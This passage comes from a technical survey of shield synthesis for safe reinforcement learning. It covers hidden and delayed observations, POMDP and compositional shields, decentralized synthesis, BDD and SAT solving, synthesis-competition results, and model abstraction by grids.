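In the games so far, the shield receives the exact state of the environment before every decision. Real sensors have a limited range and report late, so a shield often has only a set of states that the environment could be in. It may then allow an action only if that action is safe in every state of the set. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states. A model with 300 states, which is tiny for a fully observed safety game, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ of them.

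### Three bridges

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a canal at every step, using one of three bridges. The same bridge is always rotten and collapses under the robot. The game has four states: "bridge 1 is rotten", "bridge 2 is rotten", "bridge 3 is rotten" and "the robot has fallen in". With full information the game is easy, because two bridges are safe in each of the first three states.

Now suppose the bridges all look sound. If only one bridge could be rotten, the shield can allow the other two. If either of two bridges could be rotten, it can allow only the third. If any of the three could be rotten, it can't allow anything. Each state and each pair of states has a safe action, but the set of all three has none. With $n$ bridges, only the full set is losing, so a program that checked only small sets would miss the problem.

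If the robot inspects bridge 1 instead of crossing, it learns either that bridge 1 is rotten or that bridge 2 or bridge 3 is. The shield has a safe action in both cases, so it can allow the inspection, and the set of all three states becomes winning.

To solve such games in general, a program builds a new game whose states are sets. If the current set is $B$, the agent plays $a$ and the sensors then report $z$, the next set is

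$$B' = \{\, s' : a \text{ can lead from some } s \in B \text{ to } s', \text{ and } z \text{ is possible in } s' \,\}.$$

A set of states is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. The shield always has the current set, so the ordinary algorithm for safety games applies. This is the subset construction used to make automata deterministic.

The number of possible sets depends heavily on the sensors, because all states in a set must be consistent with the latest observation. If 100 states form ten groups of ten, and the states within each group produce the same observation, there are $10 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 10{,}230$ possible sets. If all 100 states produce the same observation, there are about $10^{30}$.

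If $k$ Boolean variables describe the environment, the model has up to $2^k$ states and the new game has up to $2^{2^k}$. Hidden state can therefore add a second exponential even when the safety rule is trivial. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that a closely related planning problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm avoids the second exponential in the worst case.

### Observations that arrive late

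With a delay of $d$ steps, the shield receives every state, but only after the agent has taken $d$ more actions. Suppose the reading of the water tank's level is three seconds old, and the valve was open for one of those seconds and closed for two. The level may have risen or fallen by up to 2 litres since the reading, so the shield has to consider every level within 2 litres of it.

Without a delay, the shield lets an open valve stay open for another second at levels up to 97 litres. If the valve has been open throughout a three-second delay, the level may be 6 litres above the reading, so the limit drops to a reading of 91 litres. Each second of delay widens the range of possible levels by at least a litre, and the permitted band is 98 litres wide, so no shield exists for a delay of 98 seconds.

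Handling delayed observation takes much less computation than handling arbitrary hidden state. The set of possible states depends only on the last state received and the actions taken since, so with a delay of $d$ steps, a model with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions gives a game with at most $|S| \times |A|^d$ states. This bound is exponential in the delay but not in the size of the model. For the tank, it is 4,816 states at a delay of three seconds and 631 million at 20 seconds.

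The agent's past actions can also resolve some of the uncertainty. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which one state requires action a and another requires action b. The controller must choose an action before it learns which state it is in. It can still win, because its previous action determined which of the two states came next.

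A faster method, by Chen and colleagues, first solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one, so the program can delete it before trying the next delay. Fränzle and colleagues report that even a naive implementation outperformed the direct construction, which uses a queue of pending actions. According to *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), Chen and colleagues also studied messages that arrive out of order and a bounded number of lost messages.

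Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, used this method to compute shields for a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection. The model records each car's distance in 51 steps and its speed in 21, which gives about 1.15 million states. In the other, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. Each step of delay is half a second:

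| Delay | Synthesis time, two cars | Synthesis time, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 second | 48 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 167 seconds | 119 seconds |

Without delay, the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds to synthesize. After the first step of delay, each additional step multiplied the time by 3.5 to 3.8. The car has three actions (accelerate, brake and coast), so the bound on the number of game states triples with each step, which accounts for most of the increase. If the trend continued, synthesis for the two cars with a five-second delay would take about 12 days.

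The shielded car avoided every collision in the intersection tests. In the pedestrian tests, rounding errors in the model occasionally led the game to a state with no allowed action, but no violation followed.

A longer delay also makes the shield more restrictive. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested a robot that collects treasures in a grid while a child chases it. When the delay increased from zero to three steps, the average number of interventions in 2,000 steps rose from 91 to 122, and the robot's score fell from 42.5 to 26.8.

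An engineer who doesn't know the delay in advance could ask whether a controller can win whatever the delay is. Fränzle and colleagues prove that this question is PSPACE-complete for safety games. They also show that if a controller can win with a certain delay, exponential in the size of the game, it can win with any delay.

### Shields for agents with limited sensors

The standard model for a learning agent with limited sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Actions lead to new states with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, developed a way to compute winning regions for these models. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, used these regions as shields for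 deep reinforcement learning.

Their specifications require the agent to avoid all bad states and to reach a goal with probability one. The goal requirement makes the shield keep the agent out of dead ends, like the delivery robot's cellar. The shield can't force the agent to make progress, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, possibly after a very long time.

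Whether a policy meets such a specification depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so the shield can track sets of states without probabilities. To guarantee reaching the goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that are possible in the real environment. If it includes an extra one, the agent's only route to the goal may not exist in reality. For avoidance alone, extra transitions only make the shield more cautious.

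Deciding whether the agent can win from a given set is EXPTIME-complete, even when the input lists every state of the model. Junges and colleagues first tried building the game of sets with a compact symbolic representation, but in general this did not relieve the exponential blowup. Their second method never builds that game:

1. A constraint solver looks for a policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone, along with a group of states from which this policy reaches the goal and avoids all bad states.
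2. For each observation, the program records the states in the group that share it. This set is winning because one policy works for all its members.
3. The program adds a new action, "follow this policy from now on", which counts as safe only in the states that the policy covers.
4. The solver searches again, and the program stops when it finds no new winning sets.

One example is a maze with a corridor along the top and three passages leading down from it. The middle passage ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps. The robot senses only the directions in which it can move, so the passages look alike. If it starts in one of the outer passages, it has to go up, along to the middle and down. No policy based only on the current observation can do this, because it would have to go up in the outer passages and down in the middle one. The first search finds a policy that reaches the goal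 from either end of the corridor, and a later search can use "go up, then follow that policy".

Finding a single policy of this simple kind is NP-complete. The program saves memory by storing only the largest winning sets, since every subset of a winning set is also winning. Junges and colleagues report that the method works on models with billions of possible sets.

The result is an under-approximation of the winning region. Every set it contains is winning, so the shield is safe, but the program may miss winning sets that require a more complicated policy. When it does, the shield forbids some actions that a maximally permissive shield would allow. Giving the policies enough memory would make the method complete but would bring back the blowup.

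Carr and colleagues took 2 to 167 seconds to compute shields for six benchmarks with 37 to 5,976 states. On average across the six, an agent without a shield violated the specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never did. Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states as an extra input helped it learn faster but did not make it safe.

### Dividing a partially observed model

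Larger models need a further reduction. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) compute winning regions in factored form for use in a planner. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) instead divide the model into overlapping parts and compute a shield for each. They split two of their grid worlds into quadrants. The other two also contain a second robot, so each has 16 parts, one for each combination of the two robots' quadrants.

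Each part includes the states just across its border and treats them as end points. During execution, each local shield receives the possible states that lie in its part, and the agent may take only actions that all the local shields allow. The method formally requires that every state belong to at least one part, and that each part's possible starting states include all the full model's starting states that lie in it. The program also adds the states where the agent could enter from a neighbouring part.

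They set a limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Benchmark and grid width | States in full model | Time for a single shield | Time for the compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | over the limit | 1,605 seconds |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | over the limit | 860 seconds |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds | 213 seconds |
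| Evade, 16 | not built within the limit | over the limit | 9,601 seconds |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | over the limit | 4,601 seconds |

Computing a single shield for a 257-state version of *Obstacle* took an hour and three quarters, while computing one for the fully observed water tank, with 602 states, took less than a second. *Evade* has 40 times as many states as this version of *Obstacle*, but its shield took a quarter of the time. The sensors probably explain much of the difference. In *Obstacle*, the agent observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither, so most cells look alike. In *Evade*, it can see nearby cells and scan the whole grid.

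The state counts that Carr and colleagues report don't show that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, as they claim. For *Intercept*, the largest model grew from 9,690 to 49,235 states, a factor of five. The full size of the largest *Evade* model is unknown. If the number of states grows with the fourth power of the grid's width, as the number of positions of two robots does, that model has about 166,000 states, 16 times as many as the largest *Evade* model that a single shield handled.

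The safety theorem proves that no sequence of allowed actions leads to a bad state, but it doesn't prove that an allowed action always exists. Suppose the robot could be on either side of a border between two parts of the model. On one side only "up" is safe, and on the other only "down". Each local shield has a safe action, but they have none in common, so the robot can't move. This is the problem of the three bridges, and neither local shield can detect it in advance because each treats the states across the border as end points. A single shield for the whole model would have kept the robot out of this position.

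No violations occurred in the experiments with either kind of shield. During training, 75% of runs with local shields succeeded, compared with 90% of runs with a single shield. After training, both reached 95%. The researchers chose the divisions by hand and suggest that a program could instead look for parts of the model with few transitions between them.

### Several controllers with different information

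Suppose two robots share a warehouse, and each has a shield that receives only that robot's observations. If each shield received both robots' observations, an engineer could synthesize one joint controller and run a copy on each robot. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that synthesis is undecidable in general when controllers have private information, so no algorithm can always determine whether suitable controllers exist, even with unlimited time and memory.

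The proof encodes the computation of a Turing machine. The environment sends start signals to two controllers, and neither receives the other's signals. After each start signal, a controller must write out the machine's next configuration (its tape, head position and internal state), one symbol at a time. The specification requires the following:

- After its first signal, each controller writes the machine's initial configuration.
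- If both controllers have received the same number of signals and start writing together, they write the same thing.
- If one is exactly one signal ahead and they start writing together, its configuration must follow from the other's by one step of the machine.
- Neither controller ever writes a halting configuration.

Neither controller can tell which comparison, if any, applies. When the first controller writes its second configuration, the second controller may be writing its first configuration, so the first controller has to compute one correct step. When the second controller writes its second configuration, the first controller may also be writing its second, so the second controller's configuration has to be correct too. By the same argument at each later step, both controllers have to write out the machine's whole computation. A single controller that received both signals would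 know which comparison applied, so it could write any two configurations that passed it instead of the machine's actual computation.

The specification is therefore realizable exactly when the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. All four requirements are safety properties, so restricting the specification to safety does not make the problem decidable. Sven Schewe showed in 2014 that it stays undecidable even for very simple safety specifications.

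A single controller that cannot observe the full state can track the set of states the system might be in, and the number of such sets is very large but finite. If there are two controllers, each one's correct action may depend on what the other has observed, because those observations affect what the other must assume about it. No fixed number of sets covers every such case.

The problem is decidable if the controllers can be ordered so that each receives everything the next one receives. Pnueli and Rosner showed this for pipelines, in which only the first controller receives inputs from the environment and each passes messages to the next. In 2005, Bernd Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that synthesis is decidable exactly when the system has no "information fork", meaning two controllers that each receive information from the environment that the other cannot obtain. In the warehouse, also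 sending one robot's observations to the other would remove the fork.

Even then, the worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of controllers, because each drop in information can require another subset construction. For systems with a fork, engineers can use bounded synthesis, but if it keeps failing, no general method can determine when they should stop searching.

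## Symbolic algorithms: computing with sets of states

For six vehicles on a 10 by 10 grid, a list with one bit per state takes 125 GB. The set it records may still have a short description, such as "no two vehicles are in the same cell". Symbolic algorithms store such descriptions instead of lists and compute the winning region by operating on them. They can't be fast on every game, because solving safety games described by variables is EXPTIME-complete, but they solve some games with far more states than any computer could list.

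Symbolic algorithms describe a set of states with a Boolean function of the state variables that returns true for states in the set and false for all others. Combining two of these functions with "or" gives the union of their sets, "and" gives the intersection, and applying "not" to one function gives the complement of its set. If seven bits store the water level of a tank in whole litres, the function for "level is at least 64 litres" depends only on the top bit, however many other variables the model has.

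### A decision diagram built by hand

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has a branch for 0 and a branch for 1. The variables appear in the same order along every path, and each path ends in "true" or "false".

Suppose a robot and a person move along a corridor with four cells. The bits $x_1x_2$ give the robot's position and $y_1y_2$ the person's. The unsafe states are those in which both are in the same cell, so $x_1 = y_1$ and $x_2 = y_2$. Testing the variables in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ gives a tree with 15 nodes. Two rules make it smaller:

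- If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node.
- If two parts of the tree are identical, keep one copy and let both branches lead to it.

After the first two tests there are four cases. In two of them $x_1$ and $y_1$ differ, so the answer is "false" and the remaining tests disappear. In the other two, the remaining question is whether $x_2 = y_2$, so one copy of that part is enough. Six nodes are left:

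```
A  tests x1:   0 → B       1 → C
B  tests y1:   0 → D       1 → false
C  tests y1:   0 → false   1 → D
D  tests x2:   0 → E       1 → F
E  tests y2:   0 → true    1 → false
F  tests y2:   0 → false   1 → true
```

For a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one fully reduced BDD. A program that never stores the same node twice can therefore check whether two sets are equal by comparing two memory addresses. The loop that solves the safety game uses this check to detect when the set has stopped changing.

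### The order of the variables

In a corridor with $2^n$ cells, each position takes $n$ bits. With the interleaved order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, the BDD for "same cell" has $3n$ nodes. If all the robot's bits $x_i$ come before all the person's bits $y_i$, it has $3 \times 2^n - 3$ nodes, because it needs a separate node for each possible robot position when it tests the person's first bit.

| Bits per position | Cells | Nodes, interleaved | Nodes, separated |
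|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30 | 3,069 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 60 | about 3.1 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 90 | about 3.2 billion |

Transitions also contain pairs of equal bits, because when part of the state does not change, each new bit in that part equals the old one.

The same effect appears in the harder case of the six vehicles, with each position encoded in seven bits. If the BDD tests the vehicles one after another, then after the fifth vehicle it needs a separate node for every possible set of five occupied cells, about 75 million in all. If it instead tests the first bit of all six positions, then the second bit of all six, and so on, its nodes only have to distinguish which vehicles have matched on every bit so far. Six vehicles can be grouped in 203 ways, and the whole BDD has fewer than 90,000 nodes. When the shield controls all six vehicles and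 each may stand still, the set of states this BDD represents is also the winning region of the trillion-state game.

Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, so BDD libraries improve the order by trial and error while the computation runs. When Bansal, Li and colleagues (2019) switched on this reordering in Syft, an existing synthesis tool, Syft's running time fell by up to 75% (*Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications*).

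### One round of the safety game as a formula

Let $Z$ stand for the state variables, $X$ for the environment's inputs and $Y$ for the controller's outputs, and let $\eta(X,Y,Z)$ be the next state. The function $w_0$ describes the safe states. One round of the algorithm, in the form given by Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, is

$$w_{i+1}(Z) = w_i(Z) \land \forall X\, \exists Y\; w_i(\eta(X,Y,Z)).$$

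A state stays in the set if, for every input, there is an output that leads to a state still in the set. The program removes the quantifiers one variable at a time. It replaces "there is a $y$ such that $f$" with "$f$ with $y=0$, or $f$ with $y=1$", and treats "for all $x$" the same way, with "and" instead of "or".

As an example, take a robot and a doorway. A sensor reports a person two steps before they stand in the doorway, and the robot also enters two steps after it receives a command. Four variables describe the state:

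- $d$: a person is in the doorway.
- $s$: a person will be in the doorway at the next step.
- $b$: the robot is in the doorway.
- $l$: the robot will be in the doorway at the next step.

The input $x$ is the sensor's report and the output $y$ is the command to enter. Each step sets $d$ to $s$, $s$ to $x$, $b$ to $l$, and $l$ to $y$. The safe states are $w_0 = \neg(d \land b)$.

1. Replacing each variable in $w_0$ by its next value gives $\neg(s \land l)$. This contains neither $x$ nor $y$, so the quantifiers change nothing, and $w_1 = \neg(d \land b) \land \neg(s \land l)$.
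2. The same replacement in $w_1$ gives $\neg(s \land l) \land \neg(x \land y)$. For every $x$ there is a $y$ that makes the second part true, namely $y = 0$, so only $\neg(s \land l)$ remains. Since $w_1$ already contains this condition, $w_2 = w_1$ and the loop stops.

Nine of the 16 states are winning. In a winning state, the shield allows every command for which $\neg(x \land y)$ holds, so the robot may enter unless the sensor has just reported a person. If the agent had to move before the sensor's report, the quantifiers would swap. The winning region would be the same, but the shield would never let the robot enter, because a person might be coming at any step.

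Ten such doorways have 40 variables and about 1.1 trillion states, of which 3.5 billion are winning. The BDD for the winning states has 40 nodes, and the loop still stops after two rounds.

### Where decision diagrams fail

Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the BDD for the middle bit of a product of two $n$-bit numbers grows exponentially with $n$ under every variable order. Multiplying by a small constant doesn't cause this growth, because the BDD only has to encode the carry. But models of moving vehicles often multiply two variables. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and a car's next position depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading. BDDs can handle such a model with four or five bits per quantity, but not with thirty.

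The BDDs for intermediate sets can also be much larger than the BDD for the final set. Combining two BDDs can produce one with as many nodes as the product of their sizes, and eliminating a quantifier involves combining two BDDs. In an unrealizable game, the final set may be empty, so its BDD tests no variables, even after a long series of complicated sets. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) reports that when a method merges many target sets into one, the BDDs for the merged set and the sets computed from it can become so large that each operation is slow.

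A small BDD doesn't limit the number of rounds either. If the environment needs a million steps to force a violation from some state, the loop takes a million rounds to remove that state. Bansal and colleagues observed this in games built on binary counters, where the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of bits. In these games, computing the winning region could take over 90% of the running time.

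### Turning the winning region into a shield

Once the program has the winning region $w$, the allowed outputs are those for which $w(\eta(X,Y,Z))$ is true. A shield that checks proposed actions can evaluate this function directly, following one branch per variable. With five possible actions, a pre-shield evaluates it five times per step.

A post-shield also has to produce a substitute action, and a hardware shield needs a circuit that computes one. Computing the action can take far more work than solving the game. Suppose the environment sends a composite number at each step and the controller must answer with two factors greater than 1. The game has a single state, and the controller can always win because every composite number has such factors. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. But a circuit that produces the answers has to factor numbers, and nobody knows how to build a polynomial-size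 circuit that does this.

In less extreme cases, the circuit exists but is large. The simplest construction turns every BDD node into a switch that selects one of two signals, so a BDD with a million nodes gives a circuit with a million switches. If a state has several safe outputs, the choice among them affects the circuit's size, and there are far too many combinations of choices to try them all.

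A tool can solve more games than another but produce less compact controllers. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 the BDD version of the tool Knor solved 276 of 303 parity games in the synthesis track, while Strix solved 260. Yet Knor scored only 253 points for the size of its circuits, compared with 375 for Strix. Knor used a simple node-by-node construction of this kind.

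### Satisfiability solvers instead of diagrams

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for values that make a Boolean formula true. It works on the formula as written, so a multiplier appears as a circuit of modest size instead of an exponential BDD. Solving the formula may still take exponential time. The tool Demiurge computes winning regions with SAT solvers, roughly as follows:

1. Start with the formula for all safe states.
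2. One solver proposes a state in the current set and an input.
3. A second solver looks for an output that keeps the game in the set. If it finds one, the first solver has to propose a different case.
4. If no output works, the state is losing. The second solver identifies the variable values that its proof used, and the program removes every state with those values.
5. Stop when the first solver has no cases left. The remaining set is the winning region.

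Step 4 makes the method practical. In the doorway game, the solver might propose the state in which $s$ and $l$ are true and $d$ and $b$ are false. The proof that this state is losing uses only $s$ and $l$, so the program removes all four states in which both are true. When the proofs use many variables, each removes few states, and the method lists losing states almost one by one.

LazySynt, a 2018 tool, searches in both directions. It generates a candidate controller, checks it by searching backwards from the errors, and adds constraints to rule out any failures it finds. Other tools use quantified Boolean formula solvers, which directly accept conditions of the form "for all inputs, there is an output".

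### The safety track of the synthesis competition

*The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* reports that the first two editions of the competition had only safety specifications. Each benchmark is a circuit of AND gates, inverters and one-bit memory cells that signals an error when the safety rule is violated, and the inputs set by the controller are marked. Because the specification is already a circuit, tools don't have to translate a formula, so the safety track measures only game solving. This makes it the competition's closest match to shield synthesis with a model given as variables and update rules.

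Its results are old. Jacobs and colleagues report that only one tool, Simple BDD Solver, was updated in 2018, and the ranking stayed the same as in 2017. LazySynt took part unranked. The organizers added randomly generated benchmarks in 2019, but nobody submitted another new or updated safety tool through 2021. Simple BDD Solver runs the fixpoint loop described above, in some configurations on a simplified game that it refines when necessary.

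On the parity track's 122 benchmarks in 2020, switching Knor from an explicit game graph to BDDs reduced its solving time from 12.7 to 1.6 seconds. Both versions solved every benchmark, but the benchmarks were easy, and most of the time went into reading the input and building the game. On 217 deliberately hard parity games in 2021, Knor's BDD version solved 216 and Strix solved 150.

### Building the automaton: experiments from 2017 to 2019

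When the input is a formula, the program must first build the specification automaton, and in the early experiments this step failed more often than solving the game. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara et al., 2017) presented Syft, a tool for finite-trace LTL, in which every run ends after finitely many steps. Syft uses an older program, MONA, to build the automaton. MONA lists the states one by one and stores only the transitions as BDDs. Syft then numbers the states in binary, using $\log_2 |S|$ variables for $|S|$ states, and solves the game symbolically.

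They compared Syft with a version that solved the same games on an explicit graph. On random combinations of five basic formulas, the explicit version's performance declined sharply at about 30 variables, while Syft could handle more than 40. Beyond 50, both usually failed because MONA could not finish building the automaton. When MONA finished, Syft solved almost every game.

A related tool, SSyft, handles Safety-LTL synthesis, which is doubly exponential in the worst case. It uses MONA to build an automaton that recognizes violations, then deletes the error states and runs the loop for safety games. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 395 formulas with a limit of 60 seconds each. They turned the formulas into safety properties by replacing each "until" with a version that must come true within one to five steps.

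| Tool | Approach | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| SSyft | automaton for violations, BDDs | 339 |
| Acacia+ | full LTL, compact sets of states | 182 |
| Horn-SAT program | safety game listed state by state | 159 |
| Unbeast | full LTL, BDDs | 132 |

Unbeast also uses BDDs and came last, so BDDs alone don't explain SSyft's lead. Unbeast and Acacia+ were built for full LTL and did not use the simpler automata that safety formulas allow. The Horn-SAT program uses a solver but is not symbolic, because it creates a variable for every combination of state, input and output. Its clauses reproduce the linear-time algorithm for explicit graphs. It kept up with SSyft on the shortest deadlines, then fell behind quickly as the automata grew. SSyft's lead shrank at longer deadlines, again because MONA could not build the automata.

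Keeping the automaton symbolic from the start seems an obvious remedy, but Bansal and colleagues found that it has a cost. Specifications usually consist of many requirements joined by "and". A program can build a small automaton for each one and combine them as BDDs, but it then skips minimization, the merging of equivalent states. After many combinations the unnecessary states outweigh the savings. Their tool Lisa uses both representations:

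1. Build the smallest explicit automaton for each requirement.
2. Combine the two smallest automata and minimize the result. Repeat this while they remain small.
3. Once the smaller of the two has more than 800 states, or their product could exceed 2,500, convert everything to BDDs and combine the rest without minimizing.

Minimization typically cut the number of states to between a half and a third. That is a large saving in a list, but it removes only one or two variables from a BDD. Although the specifications had between 3 and 200 parts, Lisa usually needed only one to three symbolic combinations. With an hour and 8 GB of memory for each of 454 benchmarks, the three methods built the following numbers of automata:

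| States in the smallest possible automaton | MONA | Lisa, explicit only | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 10,000 | 48 | 60 | 74 |
| at least 100,000 | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| at least 500,000 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| all benchmarks built | 307 | 338 | 372 |

The thresholds came from trial and error, and for one family of games the researchers raised the second one to 300,000.

These experiments overstate how often the automaton is the bottleneck for a shield. Of Lisa's 454 benchmarks, 400 were random combinations whose games needed only two or three rounds, however large the automaton. By contrast, a shield for the six vehicles has a tiny specification automaton and a huge environment model, so solving the game takes nearly all the computation.

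### The leading tools of 2025 and 2026

Like Strix, newer tools start solving the game before the automaton is complete. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) introduces Cosy, which splits a finite-trace specification into parts, solves games while it builds the automata, and combines the results step by step. The paper reports that Cosy outperformed Lisa and three other leading tools on 3,380 benchmarks, of which 3,200 were again random formulas.

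Spot, the library behind the competition tool ltlsynt, now translates formulas called obligations directly into diagrams, using the method described in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*. Obligations are Boolean combinations of safety properties and requirements that something happen at least once. At least 262 of the 959 distinct LTL specifications in the SYNTCOMP collection are obligations. Each automaton state is a formula still to be satisfied. Each state has a diagram whose leaves are next states instead of "true" or "false".

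For example, the rule that a robot arm must stay still after an alarm can be written as G(alarm → G still). The automaton starts with this formula as its state and stays there while there is no alarm. If there is an alarm and the arm is still, the next state is the original formula together with "G still". If there is an alarm and the arm moves, the next state is "false". The automaton stays in the second state while the arm is still and goes to "false" otherwise. Spot finds only these three states because it merges logically equivalent formulas.

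The game solver works on the diagrams while Spot builds them. The developers report that translation and synthesis are substantially faster. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the approach to finite-trace specifications with hidden inputs. In this setting, the tool builds sets of possible states only as the game reaches them.

Spot still lists the automaton's states one by one, so the full automaton for the repeated-block rule remains too large to build. Stopping early also saves less work for a maximally permissive shield than for an ordinary controller.

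*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* provides the best recent evidence on where synthesis fails. Its prototype, which looks for the most valuable guarantees that a controller can give, ran on 1,145 benchmarks from SYNTCOMP's finite-trace track with a limit of 300 seconds. The best of four variants solved 1,060. Of the other 85, 30 timed out while the tool was building automata and 55 failed at a later stage. Building the automaton is therefore no longer always the main obstacle, although the proportions may differ for ordinary synthesis, which is an easier task.

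### When symbolic methods help

The number of states in a game is a poor guide to whether BDDs will suit it. The BDD for ten doorways with a trillion states needs 40 nodes, but almost every set of states over only 30 variables needs tens of millions. For such a set, a plain list with one bit per state takes 134 MB, which is less than the BDD takes. A BDD is compact only if the set has some regularity that the variable order can exploit.

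An engineer can look for that regularity by splitting the list of variables at any point and counting the different conditions on the later variables that could remain once the earlier ones are known. For the corridor, an interleaved order leaves only a few at every split, while testing the vehicles one after another leaves 75 million. The count usually stays small when rules connect each component only to its neighbours or to a small shared total, such as "at most one valve may switch". It is often large for irregular maps and products of two variables.

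The BDDs for the sets between the first and last rounds also affect feasibility, and their sizes are hard to predict from the model. It is safer to run the synthesis for two, three and four components and record the largest BDD and the number of rounds each time. If both grow by a roughly constant amount with each added component, ten components may be feasible. If either multiplies, a few more components will exhaust the available memory or time, as they would if the states were listed individually.

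## Smaller environment models: dropped features, grids and changed coordinates

The shield for the water tank uses a model that divides the level into 100 slices of one litre. A model with ten slices of ten litres also yields a shield, but a stricter one, and one with five slices of twenty litres yields none. A smaller model usually reduces the work, whether the algorithm is symbolic or not. The engineer has to shrink the model without losing the guarantee or making the shield so strict that the agent can't do its job.

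A reduction is sound if every behaviour of the real environment remains possible in the smaller model. Suppose the reduction merges states into groups. Two rules then make it sound:

- A group is unsafe if at least one of its states is unsafe.
- An action can lead from group $C$ to group $C'$ if it can lead from at least one state in $C$ to at least one state in $C'$.

Under these rules, the smaller game allows every sequence of groups that the real system can pass through. A shield that keeps the game out of unsafe groups therefore keeps the real system out of unsafe states.

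### Features that can go and states that can't merge

Könighofer and colleagues say that a model for a delivery drone that must not hit buildings can omit the temperature and the position of the goal. Dropping a feature does no harm if neither the safety rule nor the changes in the remaining variables depend on it, as with the tank's heater.

The cart-pole, a standard control benchmark, passes this test less obviously. An agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on top of it upright. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. The cart's position and velocity don't appear in the equations for the pole, and the safety rule limits only the pole's angle. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) therefore computes the shield from the pole's angle and angular velocity alone.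 With 30 intervals for each quantity, this leaves 900 combinations instead of 810,000. If the rule also required the cart to stay on a short track, the shield would need the cart's position and velocity too.

The synthesis tool in *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) fixes every omitted variable at its initial value, which is not the same as dropping it. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only records performance, such as cost. Suppose an engineer omitted the tank's record of how long the valve has kept its setting, with "long enough to switch" as the initial value. The tool would then assume that the valve can always switch, so the shield would let the agent close it at 2 litres. The agent could not then reopen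 the valve in time without breaking the valve rule.

Merging water levels is sound under the two rules above, but it makes the shield stricter:

| Width of a slice | States in the game | Agent may close the valve at | Agent may open the valve at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 602 | 4 litres or more | less than 93 litres |
| 2 litres | 302 | 8 litres or more | less than 92 litres |
| 10 litres | 62 | 40 litres or more | less than 60 litres |
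| 20 litres | 32 | no shield | no shield |

When the valve is closed, the level can fall from 30.5 litres to 29.5 in one second, which moves the game down one ten-litre slice. The game no longer records that the level is near the top of the new slice, so it allows a drop to the next slice one second later. In the game, the level can therefore fall three slices in three seconds, although the real tank loses at most 3 litres in that time.

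With twenty-litre slices, the top and bottom slices count as unsafe because they contain levels above 99 litres and below 1 litre. Three slices remain, and the water level can cross all of them in three seconds at either valve setting, so the agent can neither switch the valve safely nor leave it alone forever.

### Grids and the moves between cells

A ball's height and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program has to group them before it can solve a game. Usually, it lays a rectangular grid over the possible states and treats each cell as a group. With $g$ cells on each of $d$ axes, the grid has $g^d$ cells. Halving the cell width multiplies the count by $2^d$.

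Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested such grids on a bouncing ball. The ball loses 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce, and the agent must keep it from coming to rest. Every 0.1 seconds the agent may hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Halving the cell width raised the number of cells from 900,000 to 3.6 million. In a cruise-control model with three quantities, halving the width raised the number about eightfold, from 190,000 to 1.5 million.

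Engineers can't always avoid fine grids by accepting a stricter shield. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) found that coarser cells could leave no safe action even at the start, as with the tank. He concluded that memory limits make the method most useful for systems with few dimensions.

Before solving the game, the program must compute which cells each action can reach from each cell. For the bouncing ball, these can be computed exactly, though the general procedure may take doubly exponential time. If the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, the problem can become undecidable.

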